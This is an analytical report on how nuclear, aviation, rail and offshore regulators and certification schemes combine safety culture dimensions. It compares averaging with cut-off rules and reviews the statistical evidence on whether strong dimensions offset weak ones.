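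The NRC changed the programme in January 2026 without settling what the thresholds should be. Inspectors used to choose among 23 aspects and now choose only among the three areas. Many events have several causes, so the choice of aspect was often debatable, and inspectors and operators spent more effort on it as a plant approached a threshold. But an operator with 20 human performance findings now learns less from the classification about which kind of human performance needs work.

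The commissioners disagreed about what to do next. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, Wright (2025) thought the programme was still too subjective, but wanted to keep it because nothing else in the oversight process captured safety culture performance. He asked the staff to look for objective ways to evaluate safety culture. Nieh advised against this, since the NRC has few specialists in behavioural science and, in his view, already learns enough from resident inspectors and industry bodies. According to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), the commissioners finally instructed the staff to reconsider the thresholds or propose another objective method.

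Other changes make this fairly urgent. In March 2026 the commissioners adopted a reduced inspection programme. According to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the programme and related changes cut routine inspection hours by 38%, and new screening will mean fewer documented findings of very low significance. King notes that at least one staff member formally objected to the proposed screening.

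When inspectors record fewer findings, a plant is less likely to reach a threshold based on the number of findings. If findings fell by the same 38%, a plant would reach the threshold of 20 in human performance only if it had problems that would previously have produced about 32 findings. A plant could therefore drop below the threshold without any change in its culture. The actual fall may be larger or smaller, but the May 2026 manual keeps the thresholds at 20 and 12 regardless of inspection effort. By contrast, a single chilling-effect letter is enough to meet its threshold, however many hours inspectors spend at the plant.

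### When NRC asks for a safety culture assessment

NRC distinguishes between two kinds of outside scrutiny. An independent assessment may use staff from the same company, provided that they have no responsibility for the areas they evaluate. A third-party assessment uses people from outside the operator altogether. A plant's column and its themes can each lead to one:

| Situation | What NRC does |
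|---|---|
| Column 3 | May request an independent assessment if its inspectors find a cultural cause that the operator missed |
| Columns 4 and 5 | Expects a third-party assessment |
| Cross-cutting issue in human performance or problem identification | May request an assessment, usually independent, from the second consecutive letter that identifies the issue |
| Cross-cutting issue in the work environment | The same, but may wait until the third consecutive letter |

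For plants in columns 4 and 5, the NRC also assesses safety culture itself, unless it has checked the third party's methods and work and decided to rely on them.

Themes are slow to lead to an assessment because reviews take place only twice a year. For a human performance theme, the earliest request for an assessment comes about 18 months after the first letter. For a work environment theme, it comes after about two years, or two and a half if the regional office waits. A plant with one Red finding faces a third-party assessment without this delay, even if the cause turns out to have little to do with culture.

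The NRC can act earlier in less formal ways. If findings in one area increase for more than one quarter, or resident inspectors are worried, the manual suggests that NRC managers consider telling the operator. But when the NRC first identifies a theme in the work environment, it typically doesn't send inspectors to follow up the operator's response, because it wants to give the operator time to correct the problem, although waiting is debatable if workers are afraid of their managers.

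Assessors have to cover all the attributes of a healthy safety culture in the list of ten traits that NRC and the industry agreed on, but the manual doesn't require them to calculate a total. For an independent assessment that NRC requested, inspectors then confirm that the operator is dealing with the weaknesses it found. They therefore use the assessment as a profile and concentrate on its weakest parts. The operator has to work on a weak trait even if the other nine are good, though inspectors still have to judge whether that work is adequate.

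### Self-assessments and industry reviews

Operators also initiate their own assessments. The IAEA guide rejects a numerical index, and the assessment team instead uses its judgement to produce a set of findings. The US industry's own guidance does not depend on a total either. A panel of plant staff reviews evidence such as problem reports and employee concerns, looks for weak traits and reports its conclusions to the site's senior managers.

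A panel can notice patterns that fixed thresholds miss. Its members could decide that the 19 findings in one area and 11 in another at the plant described earlier all came from the same overworked maintenance department. They could also give more weight to three credible complaints about one manager than to a good survey result. But nobody outside the panel can tell whether they did so or found reasons not to. The members work for the plant, so the case for naming critical dimensions in advance applies to them too.

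In its annual review of each plant, NRC must consider the conclusions of international inspection teams and of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that evaluates US plants. NRC uses these conclusions to check its own inspections and assessments, so they don't enter the Action Matrix as a colour. NRC also forbids its staff to mention the institute's conclusions in letters to plants, which means readers of those letters can't tell whether the institute saw a problem that NRC had missed.

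### Davis-Besse

The NRC added the duty to consider outside assessments in 2004, in response to lessons from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had corroded a large cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. At the deepest point, only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the pressurised coolant.

The Reactor Oversight Process was almost two years old by then, and the NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. One performance indicator measured coolant leakage, but the leak was too small to turn that indicator White. Filters in the radiation monitors kept clogging with rust and boric acid, and staff repeatedly had to clean boric acid off the air coolers, but no indicator covered these signs. The plant's operator mostly treated them as separate maintenance problems instead of investigating where the acid and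 rust were coming from.

The problem at Davis-Besse was a failure to combine warning signs, not good results offsetting bad ones. The clogged filters, the dirty coolers and the leak were far more alarming together than separately. Under a rule that takes the worst colour, good results elsewhere could not have hidden a Red finding, but there was no Red finding until somebody discovered the cavity. A strict aggregation rule protects only against failings already in the assessment. Today's thresholds might not have helped either, because they count findings that inspectors have documented, and three unexplained nuisances are far fewer than 12.

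After workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse, NRC moved the plant to its separate process for plants that have shut down with serious performance problems. Under that process, NRC draws up a checklist and authorises a restart once the operator has met its conditions. The Davis-Besse checklist covered management and human performance as well as the replacement of the damaged reactor head. Such a checklist is non-compensatory because a sound new head cannot make up for an unresolved management item. NRC still has to judge when a condition as broad as effective management has been met, and good results elsewhere in the plant can influence that judgement. The plant restarted in March 2004, two years after the discovery.

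The NRC added the main safety culture provisions to its manual in 2006. They include requests for independent and third-party assessments, so a plant that now receives a Red finding has to expect outsiders to examine its culture as well as its equipment.

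## How aviation, rail and offshore assessments combine dimensions

Nuclear regulators mostly rate and count individual problems. Assessors in aviation, rail and offshore oil more often rate an organisation on each dimension in turn, using a scale of described levels. They must then decide whether to keep these ratings separate or combine them into a single result.

### Profiles in US aviation

*Safety Culture Assessment and Continuous Improvement in Aviation* (Key, Hu and colleagues, 2023), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviews 184 publications from several high-hazard industries and sorts safety culture into eleven dimensions: the formal safety system, risk management, decision making, organisational learning, just culture, resources, management commitment, a respectful work environment, employee involvement, communication, and work procedures. Reporting is not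 a separate dimension, but the review treats reporting programmes as a source of evidence, alongside surveys, interviews and observation. An organisation whose staff are afraid to report would probably score badly on just culture, which covers how fairly the organisation responds to safety concerns.

Key and colleagues complain that many assessment tools are expensive, poorly validated or unhelpful for making improvements. The last problem is a reason to report a profile of scores by dimension, since a total score is of little use for diagnosis.

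The review also quotes the International Air Transport Association's warning that an organisation with no safety culture has wasted its investment in a safety management system (its formal procedures for finding and controlling risks). "Wasted" is probably too strong, since a scheduled equipment check does some good even in a careless organisation. But if the warning is even roughly right, averaging scores for culture and formal procedures is a mistake, because a high score for procedures would offset a low score for the culture they depend on.

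The FAA's assessments of its own aviation safety office show how the choice of questions can set the weights unintentionally. According to the National Academies, the office's 2022 survey used a general questionnaire about organisational culture, which sorts 12 behavioural norms into three groups, such as "constructive" and "passive/defensive". Drawing conclusions about safety from these norms takes a considerable leap, so the FAA had added 13 questions on safety, ten about reporting and just treatment and three about flexibility and learning. A plain average of the 13 answers would have given reporting and just treatment 77% of the weight, although nobody had decided that these topics mattered three times as much as the rest.

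In 2023 the FAA switched to questions about the ten IAEA traits. The Academies' committee approved, because such questions identify the strengths and weaknesses of a safety culture more directly. FAA officials then presented the results as a profile. Staff felt free to speak up and kept to standards, but the officials saw room for improvement in communication, continuous learning and the visibility of senior leaders.

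The speaking-up result is the most reassuring of these but also the easiest to doubt, because people who fear retribution may well be among the 63% who didn't reply. If the scores had been added into a total, this doubtful one would have offset the weaker ones.

### Separate minimum levels in European air navigation

The European Union sets a separate minimum level for safety culture at the organisations that run air traffic control, as part of a performance scheme that also sets targets for delays, flight efficiency and cost. According to the European Commission's *SES performance and charging scheme*, the EU repealed the scheme's founding provisions in 2024 but kept them applicable for 2025 to 2029.

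The scheme divides safety management into five objectives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1688* (2024) sets these minimum levels, on a scale from A (lowest) to D, for the end of 2029:

| Objective | Minimum level |
|---|---|
| Safety culture | C |
| Safety policy and objectives | C |
| Safety assurance (checking that safety measures work) | C |
| Safety promotion | C |
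| Safety risk management | D |

This is a cut-off rule with different cut-offs for different dimensions. If the levels A to D count as 1 to 4, a provider that just meets every target averages 3.2. A provider with B for safety culture and D for everything else averages 3.6 but misses the safety culture target. Fewer delays or lower costs can't make up for this, because their targets are separate. The timing is less strict for safety, because the Union-wide levels only have to be met by the end of 2029, while the targets for delay and cost apply every year.

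The Commission sets a higher cut-off for risk management because it expects a provider to use it to spot anything that could affect safety, including pressure from the other targets. The higher cut-off gives risk management priority without the need for weights.

*Union-wide performance targets for the key performance area of safety*, which covers 2015 to 2019, already set a separate target for each objective, for national regulators as well as providers. Regulators had to reach level C on all five objectives by the end of 2019.

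### How a provider reaches a level

EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2019-10(B)* (2019) describes a method that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafted for 2020 to 2024. The provider answers a questionnaire and supplies evidence, and the national authority verifies the answers. The levels have these general meanings:

- **A, informal arrangements.** The organisation hasn't agreed on a process, and what happens depends on the person doing the task.
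- **B, defined.** A process exists, but staff don't yet apply it fully or consistently.
- **C, managed.** The organisation has documented the process fully and applies it consistently.
- **D, assured.** There is also evidence that the process works and produces measurable results.

For each question, a provider can claim a level only if it meets every element in that level's description. If some elements fit level B and others level C, the provider has to choose B. The rule is therefore non-compensatory within a question as well as between objectives.

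In the draft safety culture question in EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2019-10(C)* (2019), employees at level B may raise concerns, but managers rarely pursue them. At level C, managers consult employees with different views and respect difficult questions. EASA lists stigmatising people who repeatedly raise concerns as a possible sign that an organisation has not reached level C. A provider that did this would probably stay at level B however good its training and planning were.

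High answers could still offset low ones within a single objective. EASA puts safety reporting under safety assurance, together with audits, performance monitoring, the management of change and continual improvement. Suppose a provider is at level A for reporting and level C for the other four. If the lowest answer determines the objective's level, the provider is at A. If an analyst counts A as 1 and C as 3 and averages the answers, the result is 2.6, which rounds to C and meets the target. The Commission's decision sets minimum levels for objectives, not for reporting, so how well it protects against a failure of reporting depends on how answers are combined within safety assurance.

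A rule this strict also needs levels that organisations can reach. EASA adapted its questionnaire from an industry standard with a fifth level, E, for international best practice. EASA dropped that level because it was unrealistic to expect it of every provider or in every area.

EASA's draft also describes an overall effectiveness score, but the Commission's safety targets apply to the separate objectives. A low level has mild consequences, because EASA intended the results only for recommendations and improvement plans, not for inspection findings. If an inspection shows that a provider has rated itself too highly, the provider has to lower the rating, but inspections don't raise ratings. This is sensible because providers are more likely to overrate themselves than to underrate themselves.

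According to the European Commission, each country's performance plan must contain targets consistent with the Union-wide ones. The Commission accepted Austria's targets in May 2025 (European Commission, 2025).

*Effectiveness of Safety Management*, by the Dutch air traffic control provider LVNL, reports that LVNL reached its target levels for 2020 to 2024 in 2021 and kept them in 2022. Because the targets were separate, a reader can infer that no objective was below its minimum, which a good overall score would not have shown. The report doesn't show whether safety culture was at its minimum or above it. The improvements LVNL gives as examples are updates to its safety manual, its safety plan and its documents on risk targets and unit safety. Updating documents is easier than making controllers willing to admit mistakes, although LVNL may have done more than it lists.

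LVNL's result is of little use for judging performance against the present targets, because the conditions for reaching each level became stricter for 2025 to 2029. The Commission warns that the old and new targets aren't directly comparable. A provider could drop from C to B because of the new method, even if nothing had changed in its control rooms.

### Averages of maturity levels

EASA's scale is a form of maturity model, which describes a series of stages from which assessors choose the one that fits. Mark Fleming's *Safety Culture Maturity Model*, which the UK Health and Safety Executive published in 2001 for the offshore oil and gas industry, has ten elements, including management commitment, communication and trust. Assessors place each element on one of five levels, and the average determines the overall level.

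It is easier to test this rule with descriptions of the levels at hand. The Safety Culture Ladder, a Dutch certification scheme, also has five. NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder 2.0* (2023), from the Dutch standards institute, describes them roughly as follows:

| Step | Name | Attitude to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pathological | Safety costs time and money, and accidents can always happen |
| 2 | Reactive | The company changes only after something has gone wrong |
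| 3 | Calculating | Managers drive safety through policies and systems, and workers feel only limited responsibility |
| 4 | Proactive | Everyone takes responsibility, and people admit mistakes honestly |
| 5 | Progressive | Safety is part of how everyone thinks and works |

Suppose an organisation has five elements at level 1 and five at level 5. Its average of 3 would make it a "calculating" organisation, with managers who run a safety system and workers who mostly leave it to them, although none of its ten elements fits that description. An assessor who found such a profile should probably suspect a mistake, or two organisations assessed as one, such as a well-run platform and a neglected maintenance contractor.

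The average would also be a poor guide to what the organisation should do next. An organisation at level 3 should presumably work towards level 4, but here five elements need to reach level 2 and the other five are already at the highest level.

Averaging the levels also poses a technical problem, because the steps between them, like those between questionnaire answers, may not be the same size. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, an organisation with all ten elements at level 3 and one with five at level 2 and five at level 4 both average 3. If the levels were numbered 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, because the higher steps take longer to achieve, the uneven organisation would score higher, by 3.5 to 3. If they were numbered 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7, because the early steps matter most, it would score lower, by 4.5 to 5. All three numberings keep the levels in the same order, and the level descriptions give no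 reason to prefer one of them.

The median, or middle value, avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the levels, but it is no safer than the average. With six elements at level 5 and four at level 1, the average is 3.4 but the median is 5, despite four complete failures. The minimum, which also depends only on the order, is 1. Using the minimum assumes that a given level is equally bad on every element. This assumption is easier to check here than with questionnaire scores because each level has a detailed description.

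Averaging does little harm when the levels are close together, and a company that uses Fleming's model to plan its own improvements still has the ten separate levels. Averaging becomes dangerous when a client or regulator sees only the average.

### Whether organisations can skip levels

Fleming advised organisations to move up one level at a time, because each level builds on the one before. This is plausible, because workers are unlikely to volunteer ideas about safety to managers who have never shown interest in it.

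The claim that organisations develop by passing through each level in turn is hard to test. A single assessment shows where an organisation is but not how it got there, so researchers would have to follow many organisations for years and assess them often enough to notice a brief stay at an intermediate level.

Even if the claim is true, it supports reporting each element separately, since the right next step for an element depends on that element's own level. It doesn't justify the average, because the elements could each climb one step at a time but at very different speeds.

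The claim also affects how an auditor should treat lower levels. If levels work like school years, a company at step 4 of the Ladder should still satisfy everything at steps 2 and 3. If a higher stage instead replaces a lower one, a company at step 4 should have lost some step 2 traits, such as the tendency to blame the individuals involved in an accident. NEN has changed which view it follows, and the change had a large effect on what companies could offset.

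### The Ladder's old points system

Safety culture entered European rail law in 2016, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Introduction to European railway safety culture model* (2022). ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, had already introduced the Safety Culture Ladder for rail contractors in 2012. In 2016 it handed the Ladder over to NEN, which opened it to other industries.

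A company's step on the Ladder can determine whether it gets work. BG BAU (2020), the German accident insurer for the building trade, notes that the electricity grid operator TenneT requires Ladder certification from contractors in European tenders. *Ladder tegen het licht* (2021), a feature in the trade magazine Arbo, reports that more and more clients exclude suppliers below a minimum step.

Under the old rules, in NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder Manual* (2023), auditors awarded points on six "company aspects". A company needed a minimum share of the points on every aspect, and a higher share of the overall total:

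| Step | Minimum on each aspect | Minimum total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 75% | 85% |

The separate minimums were necessary because the aspects had very different weights. At step 3, the smallest aspect was worth 350 of the 7,850 points. A company that scored zero on that aspect and 84% on the other five would still have reached the required total.

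Above the minimums, companies could still offset a weak aspect. A company with 70% on the largest aspect at step 3 needed about 85% on the others to reach the total of 80%. A company with 70% on the smallest aspect needed only 80.5% on the others.

Scores could offset each other more freely within each aspect, because the 18 "company characteristics" that made up the six aspects had no minimums of their own. An aspect with three equally weighted characteristics would reach 70% with scores of 100%, 100% and 10%.

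The points were also cumulative, so points earned on the requirements of lower steps counted towards higher ones. Step 5 required 85% of the 18,000 points available, and 13,550 of the 18,000 came from steps 2 to 4. A company with full marks on the lower steps could therefore reach the total with only 39% of the points that step 5 added. If it also met the minimum on each aspect, it would have been certified as a company in which safety was part of everything.

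NEN abandoned the points partly because companies exploited them. It explains that an organisation could give certain topics extra attention "so as to still reach the number of points needed". This is evidence that managers respond to averaging by using some topics to make up for weaker ones, although NEN doesn't report how many companies did so.

### The Ladder's current rule

The current rules, in NEN's *Safety Culture Ladder certification scheme* (2023), do not include a total score. Auditors assess five themes: policy and leadership, knowledge and skills, work processes, cooperation with external parties, and learning and improving. They rate each theme once for "preconditions", such as clear responsibilities and adequate resources, and once for behaviour. A green rating means satisfactory, orange means that the company partly meets the description and is working on the rest, and red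 means insufficient.

To reach a step, a company must be green on behaviour in all five themes and green on preconditions in at least four. The fifth theme must be at least orange on preconditions, so a single red rating is enough to fail the step.

A theme above the required step doesn't help a company get its certificate. In one of NEN's examples, a company applying for step 4 is satisfactory on behaviour in every theme and at step 5 in one of them, but one precondition is not yet satisfactory. The company gets its step 4 certificate, and the auditors mention the stronger theme in their report. The shortfall falls within a fixed tolerance that applies with or without the step 5 theme, so the stronger theme doesn't offset it. In another example, a company with unsatisfactory behaviour in some themes at step 4 gets a step 3 certificate instead.

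Steps are no longer cumulative either. Auditors compare a company with the description of the step it has applied for, and look at lower steps only if the company falls short. Companies therefore no longer gain an advantage from full marks on the easier requirements.

The strict rule applies only between themes, though. Within a theme, strengths can still offset weaknesses, because auditors rate a theme green if the company largely meets its description. For example, learning and improving has four sub-themes: reports, learning culture, workplace assessments and internal audits. Auditors could reasonably differ on whether a company with good internal audits but a poor reporting record should get a green rating for the theme.

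The rule can also hide a weak department. NEN tells auditors to judge the most common patterns of behaviour, since some people will always behave differently. At a company with 400 workers, auditors must interview at least 24 operational employees and 12 managers and advisers. If a fifth of the operational staff worked in a maintenance department where people were afraid, about five of the 24 would typically come from that department. The auditors would then have to decide whether those five were exceptions or evidence of a wider problem there.

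Fear could also affect the interviews. The report can't attribute statements to individuals, but it lists the interviewees by name, and the company's board receives a copy. Auditors also visit workplaces and observe what people do. An unannounced visit is optional at step 3 and required from step 4.

### Second chances and tenders

A company that fails a step can ask for another audit within 13 weeks if it believes the auditors made a mistake. The second audit covers only the disputed themes. This helps companies that failed by mistake but also gives weak companies another chance to pass. If auditors wrongly passed a weak theme 20% of the time and their errors were independent, a second audit would raise the theme's chance of passing to 36%.

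Both effects are probably smaller in practice, because NEN doesn't let the company change its auditors during the 13 weeks, and the same people may repeat the same mistake. That reduces the protection for sound companies, but it also prevents weak ones from switching to a lenient auditor.

For now, two contractors at the same step may have qualified under different rules. New certificates have had to use the current rules since January 2025, but older ones can remain valid until the end of 2027. A client concerned about companies that perform unevenly across dimensions should check which version the certificate lists. For example, the step 4 certificate that Normec Certification Institute issued to the engineering firm Witteveen+Bos in 2026 lists the September 2023 version.

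Clients can also bring offsetting back when they award the contract. NEN allows them to use the Ladder as a minimum requirement or as one of the criteria for comparing bids. A client that requires step 3 excludes a bidder at step 2 whatever its price, but if the client only gives extra credit for a higher step, that bidder can compensate with a lower price. GCVB's *Handreiking veiligheid in aanbestedingen* (2022), guidance from a Dutch construction safety alliance, describes major clients that want to weigh safety behaviour in a tender or include it in the contract.

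The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | What assessors score | Rule | Can good results offset a failing dimension? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA aviation safety office, 2023 | Ten traits | Profile | Not by calculation, but managers choose what to follow up | Internal improvement |
| European air navigation, 2025–2029 | Five objectives, levels A to D | Separate minimum for each | Not between objectives | Recommendations and improvement plans |
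| Fleming's offshore model, 2001 | Ten elements, levels 1 to 5 | Average | Yes | Guidance on what to improve |
| Safety Culture Ladder, old rules | Six aspects, in points | Minimum for each, plus a total | Only if it still meets its minimum | Access to contracts, or an advantage in tenders |
| Safety Culture Ladder 2.0 | Five themes, each rated for preconditions and behaviour | Green throughout, apart from one orange precondition | Not between themes, but possibly within one | Access to contracts, or an advantage in tenders |

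## Evidence on whether strong dimensions make up for a weak one

Assessors who average dimension scores assume that strong dimensions can make up for a weak one, while those who use a cut-off assume they can't. Evidence on how organisations with uneven profiles perform would help show which assumption is correct, but very few researchers have looked for it.

### What each assumption predicts

Suppose researchers score leadership and reporting from 1 to 5 at many sites and also measure how safely each site operates. If the two dimensions compensate for each other, safety rises linearly with their weighted sum. A one-point increase in leadership then improves safety by the same amount whether reporting is good or terrible.

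If good reporting is necessary for safety, no site with poor reporting operates safely, however good its leadership. A middle position is that leadership still helps when reporting is poor, but less than when reporting is good.

Accidents are a poor outcome measure for testing whether a dimension of safety culture is necessary, because they are rare. Suppose that failing on reporting raises a plant's annual chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. A regulator would want to prevent that tenfold increase, but about 90% of the failing plants would still go a decade without a serious accident. A plant could therefore have a clean record without good reporting, even though it needs good reporting to keep its risk low. Researchers therefore often use outcomes that vary more from site to site, such as minor injuries, unsafe acts or employees' own ratings of safety.

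### How regression assumes compensation

Most studies of safety culture and outcomes use some form of regression. With two dimensions, the model is:

safety = a + b₁ × leadership + b₂ × reporting

The ratio of the leadership coefficient, b₁, to the reporting coefficient, b₂, works like the ratio of two weights in an average. Whatever the data, the model assumes that a large enough gain in leadership can offset any loss in reporting. To test that assumption, researchers have to add an interaction term, usually b₃ × leadership × reporting. The effect of one more point of leadership is then b₁ + b₃ × reporting, so it can be smaller when reporting is poor.

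A regression without an interaction term can fit well even if there is no compensation. If each site's safety equaled the lower of its two scores, and the scores were unrelated and spread evenly from 1 to 5, the best additive regression would still explain 75% of the variation in safety and give the two dimensions equal weight. It would predict 2.33 both for a site with scores of 5 and 1 and for a site with two 3s, although their true values are 1 and 3. Adding the interaction term would raise the explained variation to 93% and lower the first site's prediction to 1.13, but the second site's would stay at 2.33.

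A researcher who left out the interaction would correctly report that both dimensions matter equally, but would be wrong to conclude that one can make up for the other.

### What additive studies have found

*From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities* (Navarro-García, Luque-Oliveros and Morilla-Romero-De-La-Osa, 2026) reports a survey of surgical staff at three university hospitals in southern Spain. Of 1,340 people invited, 336 took part. The paper uses ten dimensions from the older AHRQ questionnaire to model whether respondents graded patient safety at 8 or more out of 10 and whether they had reported at least one incident in the past year.

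In the table, discrimination is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the outcome above a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Each odds ratio compares entirely favourable answers on a dimension with entirely unfavourable ones.

| | High safety grade | Reported an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination without the ten dimensions | 0.58 | 0.60 |
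| Discrimination with them | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Significant improvement in the model? | Yes (p < 0.001) | No (p = 0.104) |
| Odds ratio, teamwork across units | 12.93 | 0.88 |
| Odds ratio, organisational learning | 4.00 | 0.39 |
| Odds ratio, communication openness | 3.97 | 0.81 |
| Odds ratio, management support | 3.72 | 0.85 |
| Odds ratio, non-punitive response to error | 0.97 | 0.70 |

The dimensions were much better at explaining how safe staff thought their department was than whether they had reported an incident. Staff who rated organisational learning highly were in fact less likely to have reported one. The model of reporting is less reliable, though, because only 94 of the staff in it had reported an incident.

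In the first model, if communication openness fell from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, a rise of 54 percentage points in teamwork across units would restore the odds of a high safety grade. This trade-off follows from the additive formula and is not a finding of Navarro-García and colleagues, who report no interactions between dimensions. The individual odds ratios are also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.31 to 54.67 for teamwork across units.

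Naji, Isha and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, fitted an additive model to answers from 371 employees in Malaysia's upstream oil and gas industry. Their abstract describes all five dimensions as strong predictors of better safety outcomes, but the detailed results don't support this:

| Dimension | Standardised coefficient | Published p value |
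|---|---|---|
| Work environment | 0.265 | 0.002 |
| Employee involvement | 0.111 | 0.060 |
| Management commitment | 0.065 | 0.001 |
| Communication | −0.049 | 0.280 |
| Leadership | −0.226 | Below 0.001 |

The p value for management commitment must be wrong, because the published test statistic of 0.816 corresponds to a p value of about 0.41. Only work environment therefore has a clear positive effect. Management commitment may have a larger effect than its estimated coefficient, because its correlation with work environment is 0.76 and an additive model can't easily separate the effects of two such closely correlated dimensions.

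The coefficient for leadership is negative, so using these results as weights would give a company a higher score for worse leadership. Naji and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that leaders in the industry may put production first. But their questions are about whether senior managers set safety goals and encourage reporting without punishment, so an error in the data or the scoring seems at least as likely.

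Other additive studies find that different dimensions matter. In *Association of safety climate with safety performance in pre-hospital emergency health services* (2025), competency, communication and training predict compliance with safety rules, while management support does not. If the weights for a total score came from one of these studies, the choice of study would affect how much each weakness lowered the score.

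In both 2026 studies, the same people rated the dimensions and supplied the outcome, so general contentment could explain part of the link. The Malaysian study's measures also overlap, because one of the nine safety performance questions is whether employees are always involved in safety decisions, which is nearly the same as the employee involvement dimension. The comparison of the British nuclear inventory with inspectors' ratings avoided the problem of shared raters, but it did not test whether strong dimensions offset a weak one either.

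### Necessary condition analysis

Dul argues in *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)* that correlation and regression are the wrong tools for testing whether something is necessary but not sufficient. Necessary condition analysis instead tests whether the outcome ever occurs without the condition. If good reporting is necessary for good safety, no site has poor reporting and good safety, so the upper-left corner of a scatter plot with reporting on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis is empty.

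The analyst draws a ceiling line along the edge of the empty area. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 100, and the line rises from 40 at a reporting score of 1 to 100 at a score of 3.5. A site with 1.5 for reporting, like the invented site B, could then score at most 52 for safety, whatever its other scores. The effect size is the empty area divided by the whole area in which sites could appear. Here the empty triangle's area is ½ × 2.5 × 60 = 75 and the whole plot's area is 4 × 100 = 400, so the effect size is 75 / 400, or about 0.19.

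A corner can also be empty because few sites have low scores. Analysts check this by shuffling the scores among the sites many times and counting how often the corner is at least as empty as in the original data.

However, the corner can be empty even when strong dimensions compensate for weak ones. Suppose safety is the average of leadership and reporting, each scored from 1 to 5. A site that scores 1 for reporting can't get above 3 for safety even if it scores 5 for leadership, so the upper-left corner is empty, with an effect size of 0.25. If safety were the lower of the two scores, the effect size would be 0.5. Researchers can use the method to show that a low score limits the outcome, but they still need to examine sites with uneven scores to learn whether strength elsewhere helps below that limit.

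There is little research of this kind on safety culture or climate. The closest example is *Will Improved Safety Attitudes Necessarily Curb Unsafe Behavior?* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of 186 workers on ten Chinese construction projects. Fifteen experienced observers recorded unsafe acts from a list of 14, such as entering the site without a helmet, and the researchers matched these records with each worker's questionnaire. Using observers is an advantage over asking workers to rate their own behaviour.

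Yuan and colleagues found that a good safety attitude was necessary for safe behaviour, with an effect size above 0.1, which they regard as medium. They did not find company regulation, training or the safety atmosphere among workmates to be necessary (p = 1.0 for each). Yet in an additive model of the same data, those three conditions together had a larger effect on unsafe behaviour (−0.339) than attitude did (−0.202). The size of a condition's average effect therefore doesn't show whether the condition is necessary.

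This only weakly supports a strict cut-off. Preventing 60% of unsafe behaviour required an attitude score only 11.2% of the way up the scale, or about 1.4 out of a range of 1 to 5. The 60% figure is also hard to interpret, because the observers classed each worker's behaviour only as safe or unsafe. And a worker needing a minimally positive attitude to wear a helmet is very different from a plant needing good reporting to operate safely.

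### Qualitative comparative analysis

Researchers use qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome. In the version for graded data, they score each site's membership in sets such as "good reporting" and "safe operation" from 0 to 1. A site's membership in a combination is its lowest score on any of the parts. A site with 0.9 for good leadership and 0.1 for good reporting scores 0.1 for the combination, so a high score can't offset a low one within a combination. The analysis can still identify several combinations that lead to the same outcome.

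To test whether a condition is necessary for an outcome, researchers take the lower of each case's membership scores in the two, add up these lower scores, and divide by the sum of the outcome scores. They usually call the condition necessary if the result is at least 0.9. Suppose three sites have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in safe operation, and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 in good reporting. The result is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3) ÷ 2.4 = 0.79, so good reporting fails the test because the third site is fairly safe despite its low reporting score.

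Most applications in safety research start from accidents. *Generation paths of major production safety accidents* covers 37 Chinese accidents and reports that weak external supervision is a necessary condition for major ones, with a score of 0.905. *Causal factors and configuration paths for chemical occupational accidents* (2026) examines 154 Chinese cases and tests which conditions are necessary for more and less severe accidents. Such studies may explain why some accidents are worse than others, but because they include no accident-free sites, they can't show how often a site with the same weakness stays safe.

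*How Do Psychological Cognition and Institutional Environment Affect the Unsafe Behavior* is more relevant because it studies construction workers rather than accidents. It identifies five combinations that lead to high levels of unsafe behaviour. This finding is compatible with both compensation and necessity, so the important question is whether a single weakness is enough on its own to lead to unsafe behaviour. The answer for individual workers may not hold for whole organisations.

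### Whether climate surveys predict accidents

All of this assumes that the scores measure something relevant to accidents. Cooper, a specialist in changing workers' safety behaviour, doubts this in *Navigating the Safety Culture Construct* (2016). Of 141 safety climate studies covered by earlier reviews, Cooper counted only 12 that had tried to link climate to recorded outcomes instead of respondents' own reports.

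Cooper found that studies comparing safety climate with injuries showed a weak and inconsistent relationship. In one study of 41,608 people, safety climate was related to injury compensation rates until the researchers adjusted for how hazardous each industry was. A 2010 review by Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted injuries. Cooper concludes that using surveys alone as a stand-in for safety culture is "fatally flawed", and that organisations should put at least 80% of their effort into management systems and behaviour.

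Other researchers are more positive. *Leading and lagging* (Payne, 2010), a study of process safety in the chemical industry, cites meta-analyses by Clarke (2006) and by Christian and colleagues (2009) as showing that climate is related to safe behaviour and accidents. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Clarke also found the link with accidents weak, though more consistent in studies that measured climate before the accidents. Christian and colleagues found that the shared climate of a work group was more strongly related to accidents and injuries than the other factors compared. Cooper replies that only five of the 90 studies in that meta-analysis used recorded injuries.

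Cooper is right to distrust self-reported outcomes, but some of his other exclusions are hard to defend. He rejects studies that measured behaviour a few months after measuring climate because the two measurements weren't simultaneous. If climate affects behaviour, measuring climate first is a strength. He is also more lenient towards the approaches he recommends. His evidence for management systems includes an oil company's figures on its own performance, and his evidence for behavioural programmes includes his own meta-analysis.

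Weak correlations are also to be expected when injuries are infrequent. Suppose sites' true injury rates average two a year, with a standard deviation of one between sites. Even if each site's true rate stayed constant, chance would add a variance of about 2 to the yearly counts, twice the variance between the true rates. A true correlation of −0.5 between climate and injury rates would then appear as about −0.29.

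Injury records can also make a site look safer than it is, because they may undercount injuries if employees are afraid to report them.

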